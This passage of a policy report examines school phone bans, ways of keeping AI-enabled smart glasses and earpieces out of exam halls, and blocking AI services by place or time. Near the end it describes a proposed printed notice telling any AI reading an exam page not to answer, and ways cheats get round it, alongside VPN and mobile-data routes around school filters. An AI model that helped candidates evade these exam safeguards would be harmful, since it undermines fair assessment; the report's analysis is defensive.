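Rio de Janeiro's city-wide ban in 2023 allows a stronger comparison. Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues, in *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans*, compared middle schools that had lacked strict phone rules before the ban with similar schools that already had them. Phone use in school fell substantially even though schools enforced the ban imperfectly. Allcott and colleagues report that test scores in Rio also improved. In a Chilean study they cite, by contrast, restrictions in individual classrooms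 reduced phone use only modestly and did not measurably improve scores.

Weak rules had clearly failed at many of the American schools that bought pouches. In the teacher survey, 62 percent of these schools previously had a no-show rule and 23 percent had no rule. The pouch buyers are not a fair sample of schools with no-show rules, though, because a school whose students kept their phones in their bags would have had little reason to buy pouches.

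A no-show rule might be enough for a school whose teachers all enforce it, and pouches probably help most where some teachers don't. Nobody has yet randomly assigned schools to use either a no-show rule or pouches, which would be the best way to find out how much more pouches achieve. A district that plans to introduce pouches over several years could do this cheaply by drawing lots to decide which schools get them first.

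### Who bears the cost of a ban

Even if every school punishes its students evenly, the extra suspensions probably fall more heavily on Black students. In Allcott and colleagues' test-score data, Black students averaged 30 percent of enrolment at pouch schools, against 15 percent at schools without pouches. Black teenagers and those from low-income households also use their phones 12 to 20 minutes more during school hours than White and better-off teenagers, according to Education Research Report's *Smartphone Use During School Hours by US Youth* (2026), so a rule applied equally to everyone would catch them more often.

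Unequal treatment within schools could widen the gap. Under a no-show rule, each teacher decides whether to overlook a phone, give a warning or send the student to the office. Staff who check every pouch at the entrance have less discretion, but they still choose how to punish a student who arrives without one. Allcott and colleagues had only school-wide discipline figures, so they could not see which students received the extra suspensions. A school could find out by recording the race, sex and disability status of every student it punishes over a phone and comparing these with its enrolment.

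Enforcement may also strain relations between students and teachers. Boys and girls at Dutch schools with full bans reported weaker connections with their teachers than those at schools with milder rules, according to *Disconnect To Reconnect*. In the first USC survey of American teenagers, 26 percent said phone rules had made these relationships worse, 22 percent said the rules had made them better, and the rest saw no effect.

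Some students cannot safely give up their phones. A student with diabetes may rely on one to display readings from a glucose sensor and sound an alarm when they become dangerous. A locked pouch would hide the readings, and leaving the phone in a distant locker could cut it off from the sensor. The school could let the student carry the phone unlocked, but classmates might ask why, and the student could also open a chatbot. Restricting the phone to its medical app during lessons would block the chatbot. Exemptions from an AI ban are harder to design, because the AI may itself be the aid. A blind student might use an app that describes what is on the board, and the same app may be able to answer the questions written there.

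Parents worry most about emergencies. Anna Saavedra, one of the USC researchers, told Education Week (2026) that a couple of years ago many parents opposed bans because they wanted to reach their children quickly. That opposition has weakened. TechSpot reports that support among American adults for banning phones all day rose from 36 percent in October 2024 to 44 percent in a later survey, and support for banning them in class rose from 68 to 74 percent.

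Pouches leave teachers' phones and the school's landlines working, so adults can still call for help, which they might be unable to do near a jammer. But students can't call their parents until they unlock their pouches at a magnetic base. Suppose a school has 900 students and six bases, and each pouch takes four seconds to unlock. Even if the queues were equal, opening all the pouches would take ten minutes, and during a lockdown students could not leave their classrooms to queue. Putting an unlocking magnet in every classroom would solve this, but it would give students many more magnets to steal.

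## Keeping AI devices out of exam halls

Exam boards can ban more objects than schools can, because candidates need very little to sit a written paper. A board can forbid all phones, watches and earbuds, so invigilators (exam supervisors) don't have to work out what a particular device can do. Glasses are harder to deal with, because many candidates need them to read the paper, and some pairs now on sale contain a camera and a small display that can show an AI model's answers.

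### From the door to the marked script

In the UK, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), whose members are the eight largest providers of qualifications, sets common rules for exam rooms. JCQ (2026) forbids candidates to bring in notes, phones, watches, earbuds, tablets, smart glasses or other smart devices. JCQ added smart glasses to the list for the 2024–25 school year, according to The Exams Office (2024), a support service for school exam staff. The ban covers all watches, so invigilators don't have to tell smart watches from ordinary ones.

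Schools must also display a poster outside each exam room. The current version (JCQ, 2026) warns that merely possessing a banned item could lead to disqualification. A ban on possession is much easier to enforce than a ban on use, because an invigilator who finds a phone in a candidate's pocket doesn't have to prove that the candidate used it.

Candidates then hand in any banned items they have brought. Under the 2025–26 edition of JCQ's *Instructions for Conducting Examinations (ICE)*, they should ideally leave these outside the room. Anything they bring in must be out of their reach, and not under their desks. Just before the start, the invigilator gives everyone a final chance to hand in a device. Pencil cases and drink bottles must be transparent, and bottles must have their labels removed. These steps should catch most forgotten phones and remove some easy hiding places, but a candidate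 who intends to cheat can hand in one phone and keep another.

JCQ's steps for starting an exam do not include a body search. A metal detector would find a second phone in a pocket, but it would be less useful against smart glasses, since many ordinary frames also contain metal, or against an earpiece small enough to sit inside the ear. At 15 seconds per candidate, one person would need 50 minutes to check 200 candidates, and five people would need 10 minutes.

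Schools must provide at least one invigilator for every 30 candidates. Invigilators have to move around the room and may not do other work or read the question paper. The centres of candidates' chairs must be at least 1.25 metres apart. An invigilator can spot someone looking at a phone under a desk or whispering to a neighbour. However, one invigilator watching 30 candidates for two hours can give each an average of only four minutes' attention, and a candidate reading text inside a lens may look as if they are thinking.

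Toilet breaks are a weak point. A member of staff must accompany the candidate, and the school must make sure the candidate can't get at banned material while out of the room. But the member of staff can't reasonably follow the candidate into a cubicle, so the school has to check the toilets beforehand.

Some candidates type their answers on a school laptop. Since 2025–26 the rules have stated that this laptop must not include AI tools or give access to the internet. Enforcing this depends more on the school's technicians, who have to find and remove every assistant that came with the operating system or word processor, than on the invigilator.

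The last chance to catch a cheat is when examiners mark the scripts. They may notice the same unusual wording in two scripts, or many of the same rare mistakes in two candidates' multiple-choice answers. These checks work best against copying from another candidate. If a candidate uses an AI model that gets nearly everything right, there are few mistakes to compare, and if they reword its answers, there is no shared wording either. A high mark alone isn't proof of cheating, even if it is much better than the candidate's coursework. That gap might look suspicious, but so might the reverse, now that a chatbot can write the coursework.

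### Radio detectors and jammers

Exam staff can also look for devices by their signals. *SEOYUN* (Kwon, 2026) describes a phone-based tool that records the Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth signals in an empty exam room, then reports any that appear later. The tool could detect glasses linked by Bluetooth to a phone in the wearer's pocket.

A new signal is only a reason to look more closely. It doesn't identify the person using the device, and it might come from a phone left on in a bag at the front of the room, a hearing aid or the classroom next door. Kwon points out that the tool can receive only the kinds of radio that a phone can, and that finding no new signals doesn't rule out an offline device.

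Some exam bodies use jammers instead. In India, public exam bodies have long used them at test centres, with permission from the central government's Cabinet Secretariat. Jamming a test centre poses the same problems as jamming a prison, but there is less time to solve them. An exam body that rents a school for one morning has to set the jammers to the right power almost at once, often with homes across the street.

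A jammer at an exam hall would cut off the neighbours' mobile service for a morning rather than permanently, so it would harm them less than one at a prison. The people in the exam room may be at more risk. JCQ lets an invigilator who is alone in a room carry a mobile phone only to call for help, and a jammer would block that call. A school that used one would need a landline, a radio or a second adult in every room.

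### What the malpractice statistics count

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, publishes the number of candidates whom exam boards penalise each summer in GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and in AS and A levels, usually taken at 17 and 18. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) covers the four summers since exams resumed after the pandemic:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
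| Proven student cases of all kinds | 4,090 | 4,880 | 5,155 | 5,025 |
| Share that involved only a phone or other communication device | 43.5% | 43.2% | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Share of those device cases that led to disqualification or a similar penalty | 13.6% | 17.5% | 17.9% | 24.2% |

Devices accounted for 2,225 cases in 2025, or 44.3 percent of the total, including cases that also involved another offence. The number of device cases was 4 percent higher than in 2024, although total student cases fell. The number of students receiving results rose by 2 percent, so about half of the increase may reflect a larger year group.

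The rise is clearer over a longer period. Schools Week (2022) reported 1,385 device penalties in 2019 and 1,845 in 2022. Ofqual then counted penalties but now counts cases, so these totals are not exactly comparable with later ones. The share of student cases that involve phones has fallen slightly, from 48 percent in 2018, according to Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2023), so other offences have grown faster. Outside GCSEs and A levels, FE Week (2026) reported 135 phone cases in functional skills qualifications, which test practical English and maths, up from 105 in each of the two previous years.

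Schools Week also calculated that boards issued penalties in 0.03 percent of exam entries in 2022. Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) now advises against this calculation. Each student makes a separate entry for every component of every subject, while one case can cover several components or several students. The share of students penalised is a better measure. In 2025, boards penalised 4,735 of 1,376,480 students, or 0.3 percent. About one student in 620 had a device case, if every such case involved a different student.

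That figure is a poor estimate of how many students cheat with devices. It includes students who forgot about a phone in their pocket and never touched it, because possession is enough for a penalty. It leaves out students whom invigilators didn't catch and cases where the board imposed no penalty. It also depends on schools to report their own students, which the rules require but which may damage a school's reputation.

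Penalties have become much harsher, as the table shows. In 2025, 545 of the 2,225 device cases ended in disqualification, according to Ofqual's *Thousands of students risk their qualifications by taking phones into exam hall* (2026). Cases still rose, though there might have been even more without the harsher penalties. Penalties also can't deter students who forget that they have their phones with them.

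In Ofqual's *Cheating in exams with high-tech smart devices poses growing threat*, chief regulator Sir Ian Bauckham welcomed the government's decision to require schools to have no phones on the premises. He argued that invigilators have a harder job when students may carry phones in school but not in the exam. A school-wide ban should reduce the number of students who bring a phone into the exam by accident, but it would do less to stop those who hide a device on purpose. If device cases fell sharply after the ban, that would suggest that many of the 2,225 were accidents.

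### Estimating what invigilators miss

Exam boards could estimate how many devices go undetected by checking people at random, as English prisons do to estimate drug use. Suppose boards choose 5,000 candidates at random across the country and check them thoroughly after the final warning, just before the candidates open the paper. If 25 of them still have a device, the estimate is 0.5 percent, about three times the rate in the official figures. Chance alone could easily put the result anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The true rate would also be higher if the checks missed some well-hidden devices.

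A survey could ask about use instead of possession, but candidates have good reasons to lie. One way to protect them is called randomised response. Each candidate tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the researcher can still work out the total:

share who cheated = 2 × share who answered "yes" − 1.

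If 51 percent answer "yes", about 2 percent cheated. But the coin tosses add a lot of noise. With 10,000 candidates, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, too large to distinguish 2 percent from almost none. The method suits coursework, where cheating may be common, better than exams, where it is probably rare.

Boards could also look for an effect on marks by inspecting candidates' glasses and ears at a random half of schools and comparing marks there with those at the other half. If AI devices were raising marks, marks should be lower where inspectors had kept the devices out. But if 0.5 percent of candidates gain 20 marks each by cheating, the average rises by only a tenth of a mark, which would be hard to detect even in a large trial. The random checks are the most practical of these methods because they involve looking directly for the device.

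### Smart glasses in real exams

Candidates are already taking smart glasses into exams. *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (Global Times, July 2026) reported that South China Agricultural University had disciplined several students for taking smart glasses and other devices into their finals. *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (Kwon, 2026) cites Korean press reports of candidates caught with AI glasses in national qualification and language exams. A student in China's Hebei province told the news site Rest of World that her glasses could scan a question and show the answer on the lens. According to Firstpost, she used them in any subject she might fail.

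These cases don't show how common such cheating is, because undetected cheating rarely becomes public. But they suggest that it needs no special skill or equipment. In the Hebei case, the student used a consumer product made by Rokid, a Chinese manufacturer.

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) tested such a system in December 2025 by connecting a pair of Rokid glasses to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, for a university exam on computer networks. The system scored 92.5, against a class average of 72. Accounts differ on how the test worked. Ratopati's *Chinese Students Increasingly Using AI Smart Glasses to Cheat on Exams* describes a student who wore the glasses and came in the top five of about 100. Model Perspective's *Why Exam Proctors Are Targeting Smart Glasses for Cheating Prevention* reports that the AI system took the exam itself and finished the three-hour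 paper in 30 minutes.

Whichever account is right, the score shows that the answers are worth copying, but not that a candidate could copy them undetected. A cheat would have to point the camera at each question, read the answers from a tiny display and write them out by hand, with an invigilator walking past. But if the system needs only 30 minutes, a candidate has plenty of time to work slowly and wait until nobody is looking.

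Flaws in smart glasses make invigilators' work a little easier. Firstpost reports that early users complained of overheating and short battery life, and that some models weigh up to 50 grams, about twice as much as ordinary glasses. The battery might not last through a three-hour exam, and someone who picks up a heavy pair may notice the difference. Manufacturers have good reason to fix these faults, because they also annoy customers who don't cheat. Ratopati reports that Xiaomi and Alibaba already sell glasses that look like regular ones.

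In the summer of 2026, HKUST compared two consumer models of smart glasses and tested six ways of detecting one of them. In its public summary, the university recommends what it describes as a mainly human approach, with strict bans, patrols that watch for suspicious behaviour, and physical inspection of frames. Presumably none of the six methods worked reliably without people, or the university would have recommended it.

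Rules on AI devices in exams have changed faster than ways of detecting them. South Korea's plan for its 2027 university entrance exam bans smart glasses, as does China in its national college entrance and civil service exams. In Britain, The Exams Office (2026) announced plans to offer a certificated training unit on unauthorised devices from September 2026. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), published on November 18, Bauckham told exam boards to have training on wearable technology in place by summer 2027. He added that "we cannot rely on invigilators alone" and asked the boards what else they could do.

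Earpieces could get round some of these measures. Bauckham's June warning came amid concern about "invisible" earpieces advertised on social media. Inspecting frames won't reveal an earpiece, and an invigilator can't see one deep in the ear or under long hair. But the candidate also needs a camera, a microphone or some other way to get the questions out, and each additional device gives staff another chance to detect the cheating.

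### Papers that a camera can't use

Kwon divides cheating with AI devices into four stages: bringing in a device, photographing the page, sending the image out and getting an answer back. Searches are meant to prevent the first stage and jamming the third. In two proposals from November 2026, Kwon instead suggests changing the exam paper, but neither proposal has been physically tested yet.

*PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* proposes exam papers that candidates read through special glasses, an idea borrowed from 3D cinemas. The exam authority prints the questions on a laminate that encodes the text in the polarisation of light, the direction in which light waves vibrate, instead of in dark ink. The page looks grey to the naked eye or an ordinary camera. The authority gives every candidate glasses that make the text readable, so nobody has a reason to wear their own. A hidden camera elsewhere on the body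 would need a matching filter to read the page.

The main cost is brightness. Light passes through the page's polarising film twice, on the way in and on the way out, and then through the glasses. With illustrative values of 42 percent for each pass through the film and 85 percent for the glasses,

brightness compared with plain paper = 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.85 ≈ 0.15.

The system would require raising the light in a classroom from 300 lux, the Korean minimum, to about 2,000 lux. The filters are also cheap and easy to buy, so Kwon claims only that the system makes cheating harder. Even an ordinary camera might capture the text if the printing were slightly imperfect. In Kwon's simulations, averaging many video frames could recover faint text that a single photograph missed.

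A national exam board would have to print millions of these pages, relight its halls, and provide prescription lenses for candidates who need them. That seems excessive for a paper exam, since inspecting frames at the door might achieve most of the benefit. The idea is more plausible for computer exams, because an LCD screen already uses polarised light. Kwon suggests removing the screen's front filter, adding another film, and putting the missing filter in the candidates' glasses.

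*SEOYUN* describes a much cheaper change, a printed notice that asks any AI system reading the page not to answer. The notice can't be hidden from candidates by making it tiny, because text too small for them to read would usually be too small for the glasses as well. Kwon calculates that at reading distance the eye can make out details of about 0.1 millimetres, while each pixel of a typical wide-angle camera covers about 0.2 millimetres.

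Candidates can see the notice, so a cheat can crop it out of the picture or use a model that ignores it. A model might also refuse in one sentence and give the answer in the next, so Kwon proposes measuring how often the correct answer still gets out rather than how often the model refuses. A trial would also need to check that the notice didn't distract candidates or interfere with the software that reads papers aloud to those with poor sight. The notice costs almost nothing to print, so it could be worth using even if it stopped only careless cheats, but exam boards shouldn't relax any other control because of it.

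### Medical devices and mistaken suspicion

Strict device bans are hardest on candidates who need a device for their health. JCQ allows a candidate with a condition such as diabetes to have access to a phone during the exam, but a member of staff must supervise that candidate individually while they have it. This removes most of the risk of cheating, because the supervisor would notice if the candidate opened a chatbot. It is also expensive, since a school with five such candidates might need five more invigilators, when one would normally be enough for 30 people.

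Hearing aids are harder to supervise. Many modern ones can play sound from a phone over Bluetooth, so a candidate could in principle use one as a hidden earpiece. Taking it away would leave the candidate unable to hear instructions or a fire alarm. It is better to keep phones out of range and agree the arrangement with the candidate before the exam. Staff could then question anyone wearing an unexpected ear device without stopping every deaf student at the door.

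Ordinary glasses will probably cause the most mistakes because so many people wear them. Students in China told reporters that staff checked black-framed glasses more thoroughly, according to Global Times. Suppose 4,000 candidates wear glasses and ten of those pairs are smart. If staff spot nine of the ten but also wrongly suspect 1 percent of the ordinary pairs, they will stop about 49 people, about 40 of whom have done nothing wrong.

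The harm to those 40 depends on when staff check their glasses. At the door, staff might resolve the suspicion in a minute by looking at the frame again. In the middle of the paper, the candidate could lose several minutes and their concentration. If staff confiscate the glasses, the candidate may be unable to read the questions. Schools therefore have good reason to inspect every pair before the exam starts, so that no candidate is singled out.

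Some candidates will wear smart glasses without intending to cheat. As Kwon notes, several consumer models now take prescription lenses for fairly strong short or long sight, so they may be some candidates' only glasses. Exam boards need to warn these candidates weeks in advance so that they have time to get another pair. A candidate with poor sight may also depend on smart glasses to enlarge or describe what is in front of them. Kwon suggests that the exam authority could supply its own offline aid, which would let the candidate read the paper without access to a chatbot.

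Checking ears or hair can be intrusive, particularly for candidates who wear a veil or headscarf. JCQ already has a procedure for identifying candidates whose faces are covered. A member of staff of the same gender takes the candidate to a private room, and the school explains the procedure to candidates well before their first exam. Schools could check for earpieces in the same way.

### Why more now depends on the exam hall

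Exam halls are becoming more important because AI has made unsupervised work harder to trust. In a letter to exam boards in March, Bauckham (2026) warned that AI was undermining coursework, especially extended writing. Boards had penalised only about 100 cases of AI plagiarism in summer 2025, but he noted that teachers worried about how much more went undetected. By November he had said that Ofqual would soon propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications, and would consider changes in other subjects.

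Exams taken at home have a similar weakness. The supervisor sees only what a webcam shows and has no control over the rest of the room, so cannot reliably keep AI tools out. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which sets exams worldwide, announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because cheating technology was outpacing its safeguards. British school exams never came to depend on remote supervision. JCQ's *Guidance for centres on remote invigilation* (2026) permits it only in "very exceptional circumstances" and with the exam board's approval before the day of the exam.

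Moving assessment into the exam hall prevents students from using a chatbot on it at home, but it also increases the reward for getting a device past the invigilator. If coursework counts for 20 percent of a grade and a board moves all of it into the exam, the exam's share rises from 80 to 100 percent, so cheating in the hall can affect the whole grade. Boards that make this change would be wise to also pay for frame inspections and random checks.

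## Cutting off the AI service or the internet by place or time

An authority that can't find every device can try to block their access to AI services. Schools filter their own networks and laptops, AI companies can refuse requests from certain places or at certain hours, and some governments shut down the internet during exams. None of these controls requires searching for devices, but each needs a way to tell whom the ban covers. Several fail against a virtual private network (VPN), which relays a user's traffic and hides where it came from.

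| Control | How it decides who is inside the ban | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a school's network | The device is using the school's connection | Mobile data, or a VPN that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Filter on a school laptop | The laptop belongs to the school | Any other device |
| Provider's block by internet address | The request comes from an address on a list | Mobile data, a VPN or another provider |
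| Provider's block by reported location | The device reports a position inside a boundary | A false position or another provider |
| Provider's suspension at set hours | The clock, and sometimes the kind of question | Another provider, if necessary through a VPN |
| Internet shutdown | The connection runs through a carrier that the government controls | A satellite link or a foreign network near the border |

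### Filters on school networks and laptops

When a student opens a chatbot's website on school Wi-Fi, the laptop first looks up the site's numerical address on a name server. The school's server can block that lookup. The laptop then starts an encrypted connection, usually with a message that includes the site's name in plain text, and the school's filter can use that name to drop the connection.

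With a VPN, the filter detects only a connection to the relay. Schools therefore also block known relays, but new ones keep appearing. The *2026 EdTech App Report* (2026) from Lightspeed Systems, which sells school filters, counts 11.9 million different names for such relays in the 2025–26 school year. Many of these probably belong to the same few services, which change names to avoid being blocked.

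A phone on mobile data doesn't use the school's network, and it can share its connection with a laptop. A filter installed on the laptop still works over that connection, because it checks each site before the request leaves the machine, but it has no effect on a student's own phone. Unless the school limits it to certain hours, the filter also works at home, so it blocks some of the use that a location-based ban is supposed to allow.

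Filters also block things that nobody meant to ban. The Markup (2024) reported that virtually all American school districts buy filters from companies that sort the web into categories. It found that these filters had hindered basic research on sites like Wikipedia and blocked suicide-prevention resources for LGBTQ+ teenagers. A filter that blocks a category called "AI" could also block a translation tool or a program that reads text aloud.

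### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

The first school bans on AI used simple filters to block one website. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. The bans didn't last. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

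The New York and Los Angeles school districts both announced new, much broader limits on September 2, 2026. New York's one-year moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of its enrolment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The Los Angeles moratorium covers an estimated 378,000 students.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
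|---|---|---|
| Students | No generative AI up to eighth grade, limited use in high school | No generative AI in any grade |
| Enforcement | The city drops software or disables its AI features, and staff are expected to comply | Software blocks AI tools on district laptops and tablets |
| Teachers | May use AI for planning but not for grading | May use AI on district devices |
| Next step | An advisory group reports in April 2027 | A committee reports by the end of the school year |

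New York's high schools can still use AI in career courses and in five pilot programmes, most of them for short periods. Students using Quill, for example, would spend about 15 minutes a week on it. The policy also exempts assistive technology in a disabled student's official support plan, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. These exceptions reduce the harm to students who need AI, but they also prevent the city from blocking every AI service for everyone.

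Most of New York's enforcement depends on knowing which programs contain AI. Officials said they would drop or disable the AI in 38 programs but did not name them, and the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, acknowledged that schools might have more. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, objected that the city should start at the source instead of leaving educators to work out which software broke the rules. Mulgrew has a point, since teachers can't easily tell when a company has added AI to a familiar program. The city's review might also miss this, because it currently checks software for data privacy and security.

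Students who use AI to cheat face the same consequences as for plagiarism, from a meeting with their parents to suspension. But teachers told Gothamist that AI use in homework and papers was hard to prove.

Los Angeles relies more on technology. Before the moratorium, students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools after completing lessons on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The district's software now blocks generative AI on the laptops and tablets it issues (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The district had no policy yet on students' own devices. Officials said they could track AI use on a personal device if the student was logged into a district account (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). A student can avoid this tracking by using a personal account.

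Students' phones are therefore the largest gap in the Los Angeles ban. An Ohio high school had switched off Google's Gemini chatbot, but its principal said nearly all the students already had it on their smartphones (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*). A phone ban could narrow the gap, though many teenagers under all-day bans still use their phones in class. A laptop filter would probably achieve more in a school that also locks phones in pouches.

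### AI inside permitted software

Students can also find AI in programs the school wants them to use. Canva and PowerPoint include generative AI for making slides, and Google Search puts an AI summary above its results. Los Angeles told students not to interact with these summaries. But Klein (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that a student who searches for the causes of a war may have read the answer before deciding whether to obey.

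A network filter has trouble separating Google's AI summary from the search results because both come from the same site, and blocking the site would remove both. A school may be able to turn off the summary through the administrator settings on its own laptops, if the software company offers such a setting and staff know they need it.

An English teacher in Los Angeles learned about one such feature from a student, after several students who had struggled all semester started getting A's on digital tests. The feature, part of the visual search tool Google Lens, let students click an icon in the Chrome browser, drag a bubble over a question and read an AI answer in a sidebar, without typing anything or leaving the test. School administrators could disable it, but Los Angeles chose to keep it for students who had completed a digital literacy lesson, according to The Markup's *His students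 suddenly started getting A’s* (2025). After the teacher alerted the district, the feature disappeared from his students' laptops.

Education Week (2026) reported that schools could not disable Google's AI Mode, which answers searches as a chatbot would. In July 2026, testers posing as children found that it answered every homework question they asked.

In November 2026 Google announced that access to its AI products, including Google Search, would be "entirely off" for school students next year unless administrators turned it on (Schwartz (2026), in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). A school that doesn't want AI summaries will lose the whole search engine, and its students will see a message that Search is unavailable (McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*).

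The change is much more dependable than telling students to ignore the summaries. It also has much larger side effects, since students lose ordinary search too, and it frustrated some parents and educators, according to Carrillo (2026), in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*. A school could switch to another search engine, but it would have to check that one for AI answers too.

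Other companies use age and account type to decide which students get their chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school accounts, and administrators can turn it on only for students aged 13 or over. Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, but it runs on personal accounts, which schools don't manage. Jiang reported these rules after Google opened Gemini in its Classroom software to students of all ages that same month, in districts that already gave students access to it. Age rules like these apply at home as well as at school, and a student may be able to get round them by giving a false age.

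### What the filters' logs count

Few districts were trying to ban chatbots before September 2026. Among Lightspeed Systems' customers in 2025–26, 93 percent of districts allowed ChatGPT and the same share allowed Gemini, while 46 percent blocked Copilot. The company detected 406 new AI apps during the year, more than two for every school day. A filter that blocks only the apps on a list will miss each new one until it is added.

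The same report classifies 82 percent of blocked security-related requests as attempts to bypass the filter. That share of the 3.12 billion blocked requests it analysed is about 2.6 billion attempts. This is a poor measure of how much students want AI, because the bypass category includes sites that collect games and sites that share web hosting, and many of the students were probably looking for games. Like the log at Parchman, the count may also include hundreds of attempts by one person, and it leaves out everyone who got through.

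Logs from schools that permit AI show more about demand. Securly, another filter company, examined nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI on school technology in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that about 80 percent complied with district policy. In districts that use Securly's controls, the system deflects forbidden requests, for example by pointing to general information on a topic instead of completing the assignment. In 95 percent of the deflected requests, students were trying to get their schoolwork done for them.

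These logs record what students typed, so they are better evidence than a survey of what students remember or admit. But students who knew the school could see their questions may have asked the less acceptable ones on their phones, so the true share of requests that were for finished homework could be well above one in five.

Students also used general chatbots more than those designed for schools. ChatGPT accounted for 42 percent of the interactions, Gemini for 21 percent, Securly's own chatbot for 28 percent, and other educational tools for 9 percent. If a district blocks ChatGPT and Gemini, some of that use will move to the approved tools and some to personal devices, where the filter can't log it.

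New York and Los Angeles could estimate how much AI use moves to phones by anonymously asking a random sample of students about their AI use on every device during the past school day. Ideally, they would have done this before the bans began. New York officials had admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI was being used, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), so a survey now would have no earlier figures to compare with. Districts that plan a ban for next year still have time to run the survey first.

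### Blocking a place by its internet address

An AI company could enforce a school's ban by refusing requests from the school's internet address. Devices on a school network usually reach the internet through one or a few addresses, so the company could recognise them without identifying the users. But a phone on mobile data uses one of its carrier's addresses, which thousands of customers across a region may share. Blocking that address would cut off far more people outside the school than in it.

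The company could instead use the location reported by the phone. Indoors, this is often wrong by tens of metres, so the boundary would need a margin. A margin of 50 metres on every side of an exam hall measuring 30 by 20 metres would block an area of 130 by 120 metres, 26 times the size of the hall. In a city, that could include several homes. A candidate could also send the app a false location. If the company refused to serve anyone who withheld their location, all its users would have to reveal where they were so that it could block a few exam halls.

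Italy provides a rare measurement of how people respond when a provider blocks them by internet address, although the block covered a country rather than a building. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users with Italian internet addresses and restored access about four weeks later.

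Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after the country banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Use of tools for getting round the ban rose, according to data on Google searches and on Tor, a network of relays that hides a user's location.

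Both findings would make sense if programmers needed a couple of days to set up a VPN, but some may have recovered by returning to how they worked before ChatGPT. VPN searches also don't show how many people reached the chatbot through one, so the study can't provide a circumvention rate.

The size of the loss is uncertain too. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily records from more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50 percent drop is therefore a weak basis for estimating how much other bans would reduce productivity.

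Italians had almost no warning of the block, but exam candidates know the date months ahead and can install a VPN beforehand. A two-day delay would therefore protect an exam only if candidates waited until the block began to look for a way round it. In a school with no phone ban, students wouldn't need a VPN, because they could switch to mobile data.

### China's exam-time suspensions

Chinese AI companies restrict their chatbots nationwide during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, so they don't need to locate candidates. More than 13 million people, about 1 percent of the population, registered for the exam in 2025.

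| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Qwen (Alibaba), Doubao (ByteDance), Yuanbao (Tencent), Kimi (Moonshot) and DeepSeek | The main AI platforms, according to state television |
| Restricted functions | Recognising photos and answering questions about them | Recognising photos and explaining what they show |
| Hours | During exam sessions, June 7 to 10 | During exam sessions, June 7 to 10 |
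| What stayed available | Some photo functions, but not answers to questions sent with a photo | Questions about daily life |

The details for 2025 come from Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) and NDTV's *Chinese Tech Firms Freeze AI Tools In Crackdown On Exam Cheats*, which added DeepSeek to the list. Those for 2026 come from The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses*. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked about the missing functions in 2025, the chatbots replied that the aim was to keep the exams fair.

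Photos are a sensible target because candidates have little time. Photographing a page takes a second, while typing out a long maths problem with a diagram may take several minutes and attract an invigilator's attention. If a candidate sends the picture to a friend at home to ask the chatbot, the suspension applies to the friend too, whereas a block on the exam hall alone would not. But the friend has time to type the question out, and a chatbot that still answers written questions may not recognise it as part of an exam.

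The companies could block photo recognition for every picture during exam hours, or only for pictures that look like exam papers. NDTV described chatbots disabling the feature when they detected what seemed to be an exam paper. This still lets people identify a plant or translate a menu, but it affects those with innocent reasons to photograph a page of questions. In 2025 the restrictions inadvertently affected some university students, according to Mothership. A student revising for a different exam that week would have had to type the questions or wait until the session ended.

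A suspension works only if every suitable service takes part. China's largest companies did, which would have stopped a candidate who relied on a familiar app. A better-prepared candidate could use a foreign chatbot through a VPN, or have an accomplice run a freely downloadable Chinese model on a private server. Countries where students mostly use American chatbots would also have to persuade companies abroad to suspend service at different hours for each country's exams.

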